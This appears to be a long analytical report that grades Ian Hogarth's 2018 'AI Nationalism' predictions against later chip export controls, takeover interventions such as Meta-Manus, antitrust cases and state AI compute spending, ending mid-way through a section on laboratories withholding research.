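# Ian Hogarth's 2018 AI nationalism predictions: how they held up, and Hogarth's later turn to AI safety

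## What Hogarth predicted in 2018

AI nationalism is a kind of geopolitics in which states race to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and protect their own AI industries. The term comes from *AI Nationalism*, an essay that the British investor Ian Hogarth published on a personal blog on 13 June 2018. Hogarth predicted that governments would support their domestic AI companies, block foreign takeovers of them and compete for researchers, and that this competition might make the technology advance faster.

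Hogarth studied machine learning at Cambridge and co-founded Songkick, a service that tells music fans about upcoming concerts. By April 2019 he had invested small sums in about 40 start-ups, as Thornhill reported in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth* (2019). For nine months before publishing the essay, he gave versions of it as a talk to AI researchers, investors, politicians and policy makers.

### Why states would act

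Hogarth started from the rapid progress of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He pointed to two programs from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns. AlphaGo, which trained on 30 million human moves, beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo and the best chess and shogi programs.

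Hogarth expected further progress of this kind to unsettle relations between states in three ways. Commercial uses would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested most effectively might have the strongest economy. Armed forces would gain new means of cyberattack and defence, as well as partly or fully autonomous weapons, so a country that invested early and aggressively might achieve military supremacy. More general AI would also speed up science, which Hogarth thought might be the most profound source of instability. He gave the example of a state whose lead in AI lets it build the first viable fusion reactor.

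Hogarth argued that governments would be forced to act on AI rather than leave it to companies, partly because the gains are relative, so a country can lose ground simply because a rival moves ahead. He also drew an analogy with nuclear technology and oil. Both changed the balance of power, and in both cases governments quickly became the main actors and have stayed so. He expected AI to follow the same course, with states putting their own citizens ahead of any internationalist aims.

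The pressure on each country would depend on its industries, wages and attitudes to redistribution, and on whether it had a "domestic champion", meaning a company based there that leads the world market in AI. Hogarth counted seven such companies, all American or Chinese: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. For other countries, he cited a forecast by Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google's China business, and called the outcome it described "a new kind of colonialism". Lee argued that automation would take jobs in countries that could barely tax the foreign companies behind it, leaving those countries dependent on the United States or China for money to support their workers.

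The essay then lists nine things that a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine learning research and universities.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic needs and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic champions, as Chinese authorities did with the computer vision company SenseTime.
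6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

Hogarth expected "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" within a few years. This is the boldest part of the forecast because almost nobody objects to a research grant, while a government that blocks the sale of a company denies its owners a payout and may provoke the buyer's home country.

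### The DeepMind example

Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, which he called arguably the most important AI laboratory in the world. He wrote that Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, a figure that came from the press. Google disclosed no price, and *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million, which was rather less than £400 million at the exchange rate of the time. The sale drew little political attention in Britain. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found a single mention of DeepMind in the 2014 record of parliamentary debates, in a House of Lords discussion of research spending several months after the deal.

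Hogarth did not blame the founders for selling. Staying independent would have meant raising close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 for a company without revenue, which would have been very hard in 2014, and Google had been a generous parent company. But he found it hard to believe that Britain would not be better off if DeepMind were still independent. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should now buy DeepMind from Google. He floated values of $5 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion, but thought Google would probably refuse to sell to a rival at almost any price. He did not explain how a government could make an unwilling owner sell. Google has kept DeepMind, and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023.

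Hogarth thought it unlikely that either large British party would take up the question. Conservative MPs kept citing British Leyland, the carmaker whose state rescue had ended badly, and Labour's leaders were more interested in nationalising railways, water and energy. The investor Matt Clifford, whom Hogarth thanks in the essay for comments, disagreed about Labour. Clifford wrote in *Issue #19* of a weekly newsletter that people close to the party's leadership were seriously considering radical technology policies.

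Hogarth also worried about other independent British firms, among them the chip designer Graphcore and the cybersecurity company Darktrace. He asked what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent made them a multi-billion-dollar offer, and answered, "At present, nothing." That was slightly out of date, because two days earlier ministers had gained wider powers to intervene in takeovers of companies working on military and dual-use technology, computing hardware and quantum technology. According to the UK government's *New merger and takeover rules come into force* (2018), ministers could now step in when the target had a UK turnover above £1 million, instead of £70 million. The new rules did not list AI as a sector, but a designer of AI processors could plausibly fall under computing hardware.

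### Nine claims and how to grade them

Much of the essay is analysis rather than forecast. Nine of Hogarth's claims say enough about the future to compare with later events:

1. **Protection.** States will act more forcefully to support their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and attract talent.
2. **Chips.** Semiconductors are arguably the weakest link in China's AI strategy. China was importing $260 billion of chip-related products a year, more than it spent on oil. Taiwan and the Korean peninsula, home to much larger chipmakers, will become more contested.
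3. **Antitrust.** The United States will not bring antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because for now Washington cares more about its position against China.
4. **Money.** State spending on AI is tiny compared with what is coming. If states commit themselves as the United States did to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, total investment in AI could grow 10 to 100 times.
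5. **Compute.** The processing power behind leading AI work costs companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments can afford that, so in theory Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada can compete head to head with the two giants.
6. **Secrecy.** Researchers will stop publishing some key work, to keep it from malicious users.
7. **Priority.** AI policy will become the single most important area of government policy.
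8. **Speed.** The race will potentially bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that people can.
9. **Sequence.** A nationalist phase will come before a time when the world treats AI as a global public good, run by something like a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations.

This report sorts these claims into four grades. A claim is *borne out* if events matched it and happened for roughly the reason Hogarth gave. It is *partly borne out* if only some of it happened, or if it happened for a different reason. It *failed* if events went the other way, and it is *untestable* if no evidence available today could settle it.

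Hogarth's reasoning matters most for the claim about money. Hogarth cited a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016. Growth of 10 to 100 times from that base would mean spending of $200 billion to $3 trillion. But Hogarth based the multiple on a surge of public money, so if companies supplied the growth instead, the prediction would be right about the amount but wrong about the cause. Testing the claim about speed would require a comparison with a world in which no race took place. Hogarth also didn't say how to measure whether AI had become the top priority of government, and budgets, new laws and leaders' attention could each give a different answer.

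Hogarth also deserves less credit for predicting developments that had already begun by June 2018, and there were a good many of these. On 15 January, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, announced that AI and data storage would join the sectors in which foreign investors need government approval, as Agence Europe reported in *France extends its controls on foreign investments in strategic sectors to digital*. The French Ministry of the Economy and Finance's *Foreign investment in sectors for the future* (2018) defended the plan by arguing that China and the United States had long protected their companies in this way. The new rules took effect only on 1 January 2019, according to Telecompaper's *French govt brings into force new vetting powers on foreign takeovers* (2019), so Hogarth can claim a little credit for anticipating that France would carry out the plan, though none for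 the idea itself.

The American case was further along. On 12 March 2018 President Donald Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the chip company Qualcomm. The bidder was Broadcom, a chipmaker based in Singapore, according to the law firm Goodwin's *President Trump Blocks Broadcom’s Bid to Take Over Qualcomm* (2018). Hogarth's chronology includes both episodes, along with growing American use of national security reviews against Chinese investors and a proposal in Washington to block business partnerships with Chinese companies. The United States was therefore already using two of the four measures at the bottom of the list and considering a third. Hogarth had no recent case of the fourth, nationalisation.

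The essay sets almost no deadlines, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Hogarth expected the rare measures "over the next few years" and ruled out antitrust action "for now". Both phrases are vague, but neither can reasonably cover the eight and a half years to the end of 2026. The essay gives no date for the shift to AI as a global public good, so that prediction isn't wrong just because the shift hasn't happened yet.

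### Reception and the quarrel over "arms race"

Clifford called the essay "a must read", but pointed out that one of its models for cooperation, the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, had failed. *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, an article on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, reported that the term caught on immediately. It listed China, the United States, India, Britain and France as having announced some form of AI nationalism by the end of August 2018. The following spring, Spence wrote in *The birth of AI nationalism* (2019) that the prediction "does not appear to be an exaggeration". The evidence at that stage was mostly national strategies and speeches, which show governments' ambitions in AI more clearly than they show protectionist policy.

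The main objection, that talk of a race can help cause one, was older than the essay. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accepted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, but warned that both the rhetoric and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) argued that the danger for each country is less that it will fall behind than that the perception of a race will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. In *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, McInerney cited Hogarth and traced the American version of the race narrative to much older Western fears of Asia.

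*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a later form of the objection, arguing that American officials and AI companies invoke the race with China to resist regulation at home. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology leaders promoted the idea of a race in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Hogarth had described governments reacting to instability caused by the technology. If companies talked governments into the race, some of the policies he predicted may have been adopted for a different reason, which affects how his predictions should be graded.

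Hogarth anticipated the complaint. He used "arms race" mainly as a figure of speech for any competition in which part of the value of what each side builds comes from being ahead of the other, and to a lesser extent to refer to actual weapons. He also insisted that predicting something is different from approving of it, and called nationalism "a dangerous path".

The answer about figurative language does little to address the objection, because a perceived race can push governments into haste whether or not weapons are involved. The distinction between predicting and endorsing is fair, but Hogarth did endorse a milder version of what he predicted. He borrowed George Orwell's contrast between defensive patriotism and power-seeking nationalism to argue that "a kind of AI Patriotism" would probably be good for smaller countries in the short term. He also urged Britain to invest in its AI companies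 and protect them, so in Britain, at least, he was campaigning as well as forecasting. In 2024, the AI Now Institute called the essay prescient and also concluded that arms-race narratives had led British AI policy "down a blind alley". The essay could not have influenced the French announcement or the Qualcomm decision, because both came months before it appeared.

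## What governments did: export controls, blocked takeovers and antitrust cases

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, probably the most important step any government has taken in the AI race since 2018. Hogarth had named chips as China's weakness, but his list of nine policies leaves out export controls, which deny a rival the means to build AI. The list covers what a state can do with its own companies and with foreigners who want to buy, fund or join them. The closest item is a ban on partnerships between domestic and foreign companies.

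Laws, orders and court rulings are good evidence of what a state did and the reason it gave, but weaker evidence that AI was the motive, because the same action can also serve military, commercial or competition policy.

### The American chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods that companies need a licence to export. It normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", while applicants have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review". The rules also cover many chips made in foreign factories that use American technology. This matters because Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, has them made in Taiwan by TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker.

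The first AI chip controls came on 7 October 2022. They restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed licences for high-performance chips, chipmaking equipment and parts destined for Chinese supercomputers. Americans also needed a licence to help certain factories in China produce advanced chips. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories in China were reviewed case by case.

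The stated reasons included weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. One official also cited China's aim to become a world leader in AI by 2030. AI was part of the official case from the start, but always alongside military and human rights concerns.

The 2022 rules covered only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a revision to reinforce the controls in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The new test was based on computing power alone, according to *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*, a notice from the US National Association of Manufacturers.

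In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. Its "AI Diffusion Rule" would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Most of the rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

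Washington then loosened the controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra, a legal news service, reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, on several conditions:

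- Exports must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The testing requirement brings chips from Taiwan through the United States, where a 25% import tariff applies before they go on to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The 2022 controls kept chips from a rival, and relaxing them brought money and customers to a domestic champion, so both policies had a nationalist justification. Hogarth's theory fits either policy, which makes it less useful for predicting which one a government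 will choose.

China then restricted the trade from its side. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent received their first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences. Each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

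Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power.

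The latest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips rented remotely. Before it, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could still use one over the internet in a third country's data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

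The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Whatever the rule's purpose, it gives American companies the kind of advantage Hogarth expected governments to create.

Officials said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule addressed a real gap in the controls.

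Hogarth was largely right about chips. Both Republican and Democratic administrations treated them as China's weak point, and Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's products four years after the first controls. His expectation that Taiwan and the Korean peninsula would become more contested is harder to judge. An H200 made in Taiwan now needs permission from both Washington and Beijing to reach a Chinese customer, so Taiwan's factories are part of the dispute, but the conflict over the island is decades older than AI. South Korea's chipmakers have had trouble with the controls mainly because they own factories in China, which is more a commercial problem than a struggle over the peninsula.

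### Nvidia's bid for Arm

Hogarth expected governments to question, block "or perhaps even" reverse takeovers of important AI companies. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since 4 January 2022, lets ministers review, impose conditions on, block or unwind deals that may threaten national security, whatever the company's turnover. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, and a deal that goes ahead without the required approval is legally void. Those sectors include AI, which the British rules of June 2018 had left out.

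The largest test of a chip takeover, Nvidia's bid for Arm, began under the older rules. In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for the Cambridge company, whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone. Arm had not been British-owned since the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2016. The British government intervened on national security grounds in April 2021 and ordered an in-depth inquiry into security and competition that November. The European Commission opened a competition inquiry. In December the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the sale, arguing that Nvidia could use its control of Arm's designs to hold back rival chipmakers.

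Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale of Arm to Nvidia in February 2022, citing regulatory obstacles, though no government had formally prohibited it. Regulators in Brussels and Washington objected mainly on competition grounds, and Britain also raised security concerns. The American lawsuit fits Hogarth's theory badly, because a government intent on building up domestic champions would have welcomed the purchase. The outcome did not restore British control of Arm either, since SoftBank kept about 90% of the company and listed the rest in New York in 2023.

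### Meta and Manus

A much closer match came from China. Manus is an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as web research and report writing on its own. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, laying off staff in China. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI, which became a problem after the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round.

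Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon began investigating the deal, which Meta said "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The following spring, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds.

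Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some data from after the sale. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) described this as a full unwinding, and the state newspaper China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called it a rare one. The founders were back in charge by September. The company's long-term ownership was still unclear, though Tencent might become the largest shareholder (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026).

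The Manus case is the strongest evidence for Hogarth's claim about protection. He had asked whether Britain should take DeepMind back from Google. China took back Manus, a much less important company, within months of its sale and after it had left the country. The dispute was also plainly about AI, since Manus sold little else.

### The British companies Hogarth worried about

Britain now had its new law, but ministers did not use it to keep the companies named in the essay independent.

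| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| DeepMind (AI research) | Google has owned it since 2014 |
| Graphcore (AI chips) | SoftBank bought it in July 2024 |
| Darktrace (cybersecurity) | The American investment firm Thoma Bravo bought it in October 2024 for about $5.3 billion |
| BenevolentAI (drug discovery) | Joined the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2022 and left it in 2025, after a merger with the private company Osaka Holdings |
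| Prowler (decision-making software) | Became Secondmind in 2020 and turned to engineering software for carmakers |
| Ocado (warehouse automation) | On the London stock exchange since 2010, and still there at the start of 2026 |

Graphcore and Darktrace went to foreign buyers, though not to the technology giants that Hogarth had feared. Graphcore sold for around $600 million, according to press reports, which was far below the multi-billion-dollar offers he had imagined and less than investors had put into the company. Graphcore had struggled to compete with Nvidia and needed money, so blocking the sale could have ruined it.

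In the year to March 2024 the British government received 906 notifications under the Act, called in 41 deals for closer review, attached conditions to five and blocked none. Earlier interventions had been tougher, but mainly towards buyers linked to China. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, and that November they told the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of its stake in a Welsh factory. Hogarth had worried about both American and Chinese buyers, but Britain screened buyers by how far it trusted their home country, and it usually approved American and Japanese ones.

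Hogarth's claim about protection therefore held up for China, and for the United States in its dealings with China, but only partly for Britain. He also expected states to compete for talent, but American policy has moved partly in the opposite direction. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States.

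### Investment limits and state ownership

Two months after Hogarth's essay, Congress adopted the seventh policy on his list by giving the American committee that reviews foreign investment new powers over minority stakes in companies with sensitive technology. The United States later restricted its own investors as well, which was not on his list. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from funding certain Chinese AI developers, including those building systems for military use or mass surveillance, and those training models with more than 10^25 calculations for any purpose. Investors must report some deals involving smaller models.

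Together with the chip controls, these rules have partly separated the two countries' industries, as Hogarth foresaw in his eighth policy, blocked partnerships. Manus is an example of how the measures can combine. American limits gave the company a reason to leave China, and China then refused to let an American company keep it.

Neither the United States nor China has fully nationalised a leading AI company. The closest American step towards state ownership came in August 2025, when the government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money from grants it had already awarded. The government received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It wanted to keep advanced chip manufacturing in the United States, and the purchase was a form of direct investment, the fourth policy on Hogarth's list. In China, state-backed funds took 1% stakes in subsidiaries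 of ByteDance and Alibaba, an arrangement that was only under discussion when Hogarth wrote. Those stakes appear to have had more to do with controlling online content than with AI.

Governments have also tried to direct AI companies without owning them. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, against the AI developer Anthropic. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its ban on the military using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Hogarth had imagined states protecting their champions from foreigners, but in this case a state threatened one of its own champions to get the use of its technology.

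### The antitrust cases

Hogarth wrongly predicted that rivalry with China would spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action. He had cited Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, in which Zuckerberg argued that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The US Justice Department under Trump sued Google in October 2020, during a trade conflict with China. The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere.

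The Google case concerned the billions of dollars a year that the company paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and kept asking after Trump returned to office. In September 2025 Mehta refused. He let Google continue to pay for placement, but barred exclusive contracts and required it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google had also lost a second federal case, over advertising technology, in April 2025. In the Amazon case, the court set the trial for February 2027.

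Rivalry with China did not prevent the antitrust cases, but it may have had some influence on the remedies. Google argued publicly that the government's proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department said a forced sale could have unintended effects on a fast-changing industry, but did not give China as a reason.

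AI mattered more to Mehta's decision. He let Google keep Chrome partly because he thought chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to compete seriously with its search business, which made him more cautious about intervening in the market. Hogarth did not anticipate this reason, which concerned competition in search rather than Washington's need for a champion against China.

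## What was spent and who paid: state compute, public money and private firms

Spending on AI has grown about as much as Hogarth said it might, but companies supplied most of the new money, which he had expected to come from states.

Hogarth started from McKinsey's figure of $20 billion to $30 billion for large technology companies' AI spending in 2016. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, or 25 to 37 times McKinsey's figure, which is within Hogarth's range of 10 to 100 times.

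The two figures measure different things. McKinsey estimated what a wider group of companies, including Baidu, spent on AI research, deployment and acquisitions. The 2026 plans cover data centres, chips and Amazon's warehouses, but not researchers' salaries. A fairer comparison is with the same four companies' capital spending in 2016, which was about $30 billion according to their annual accounts. The 2026 plans are about 25 times that, although neither total shows how much went to AI.

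### State compute programmes

Britain's main programme is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers, start-ups and public bodies can use for free. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government put £250 million into the first stage. Most of it paid for Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI and Dawn, the Cambridge machine, both use chips from American companies: Isambard-AI has about 5,400 from Nvidia, while Dawn began with Intel chips and gained AMD ones in a £36 million upgrade in 2026.

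Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and in every round of applications, researchers requested more computing time than was available, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. An official evaluation by the consultants London Economics, however, found that supply had met demand during the early period it studied, though signs of a shortage were starting to appear. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking between November 2025 and November 2026, and most private AI data centres are not in that ranking.

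Salmon also reports an estimate by another consultancy, Technopolis, that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute. That looks too high as a share of total computing time. Technopolis put current demand at 33 billion to 40 billion chip-hours a year, and Isambard-AI can supply at most about 47 million, close to 0.1% of that demand. The 15% may instead describe the work of the people Technopolis surveyed, who disproportionately used the national machines.

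The European Union's plan is much larger but at a much earlier stage. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. The announced budget is €30 billion, and €20 billion of that would come from private investors. Of the €10 billion in public money, the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed.

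The public share would be a promise to buy computing time. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, calls this acting as an "anchor customer". The arrangement resembles the fifth policy on Hogarth's list. EuroHPC has since moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 so that governments can settle their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Nobody has started building, and the chips will still come from America, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

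India chose to subsidise the use of privately owned chips. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.1 billion) over five years and offers start-ups and academics access to more than 38,000 chips. The government has been slow to spend the money. It spent 190 million rupees in 2024–25, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian research group. It then cut the next year's budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion, as Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows, and set aside 10 billion for 2026–27. By the end of its third year the mission will have used less than a fifth of its budget.

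Demand has also been weak. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. The whole fleet could supply that in about ten days, although the 20 Indian models the mission supports may have a separate allowance. Officials now want the owners to sell spare capacity abroad until Indian demand picks up, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

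In the United Arab Emirates, G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building a one-gigawatt data centre that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The partners announced it in May 2025 and planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The project needs American export licences for its Nvidia chips, and in November 2025 the US government approved the export of up to 35,000 of the newest ones to G42.

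South Korea's largest scheme is mostly private. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 for the government's programme and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver.

### How sovereign the compute is

All five of these programmes rely on American chip designers and foreign factories, though governments often call them "sovereign". India's government notes in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that such chips are "primarily manufactured in one country".

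Owning chips also does not secure access to the best models. After a US export order banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models, the company chose in June 2026 to take them offline for everyone (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). British firms that had started building on Fable 5 lost it overnight. Hogarth feared a similar dependence in 2018, although he was writing about taxes and welfare payments.

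Britain has responded by trying to create its own suppliers. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out a £1.1 billion plan from June 2026, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030. Ministers have promised to spend £150 million of that on new kinds of chips for running AI models, and they hope British start-ups such as Fractile and Olix will win the orders. Those companies would still need a foreign factory, because Britain has no plant that makes the most advanced chips.

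### Public money and private pledges

Ministers tend to announce public spending alongside company pledges, which makes the state's contribution look bigger. Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, counted "comfortably over £4bn" for British AI in the week of the June plan, but only about £1.1 billion of the new money was public. AMD pledged up to £2 billion over five years and the cloud company Nebius about £1.7 billion. Nvidia's £2 billion for start-ups was also in the news that week, but it dated from the previous September.

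The EU's full €10 billion, Britain's £2 billion for public compute and the entire budget of India's mission add up to about $15 billion, spread over several years. That is 2% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

China is the most likely exception. Bank of America analysts estimated in 2025 that the Chinese government would provide up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that year's 600 billion to 700 billion yuan of AI capital spending. If the upper figure was right, the Chinese state paid for more than half, as Hogarth expected states to do, but even that amount was much smaller than American companies' budgets. American governments also help companies with tax breaks and faster permits, which spending totals don't include.

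Britain offers the most direct test, because Hogarth asked what would happen if it stopped spending about £500 million on AI over several years and spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. A generous count of recent commitments comes to £4.3 billion:

- £2 billion for public compute
- £1.1 billion for the hardware plan
- £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British start-ups
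- £700 million in the October 2026 Budget

Some of these overlap, and most of the money is for the years to 2030. The total is eight or nine times the sum Hogarth complained about, but less than a tenth of defence spending in 2018. His claim about money was therefore partly right. Investment grew by roughly the multiple he gave, but governments did not undertake the Manhattan Project that was supposed to cause it.

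### Whether smaller states can compete

Hogarth thought that countries such as Germany or Britain could in theory afford to compete on compute. That still holds for training a single model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 calculations, including some that advanced the frontier.

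By a rough estimate, 10^26 calculations take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each doing about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second at 40% of its top speed. Isambard-AI could provide those chip-hours in a year and a half if it did nothing else. At 140 rupees an hour, roughly the lowest bid for an H100 in India's programme, they would cost 9.8 billion rupees (a little over $100 million), which is almost exactly the IndiaAI Mission's budget for 2026–27.

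But the final training run is only part of the cost. A leading developer also pays for thousands of experiments, for scarce researchers and for the chips that serve its customers. Amazon plans about £160 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than three times the defence budget that Hogarth used to suggest an enormous effort. Few governments could match what the AI leaders are spending in 2026, though governments could have outspent the leaders of 2018.

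The best-known developer outside the United States and China is Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as the main investor. That was a huge sum for a European start-up but just under 1% of Amazon's planned spending. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable ones came from China. Britain's DeepMind also works at the frontier, but Google owns it.

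No smaller state has produced a rival to these companies, so the claim has failed as a forecast so far. But Hogarth qualified it with "in theory", and none of the countries he named has spent enough to test it properly. British officials don't seem to want to spend that much. Hazell reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior official responsible for AI, wants Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy foreign models.

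### What the laboratories stopped publishing

Hogarth predicted that researchers would keep some important work private so that malicious users could not exploit it. The first prominent case came within eight months, in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, for fear that people would use it for spam and disinformation. OpenAI released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

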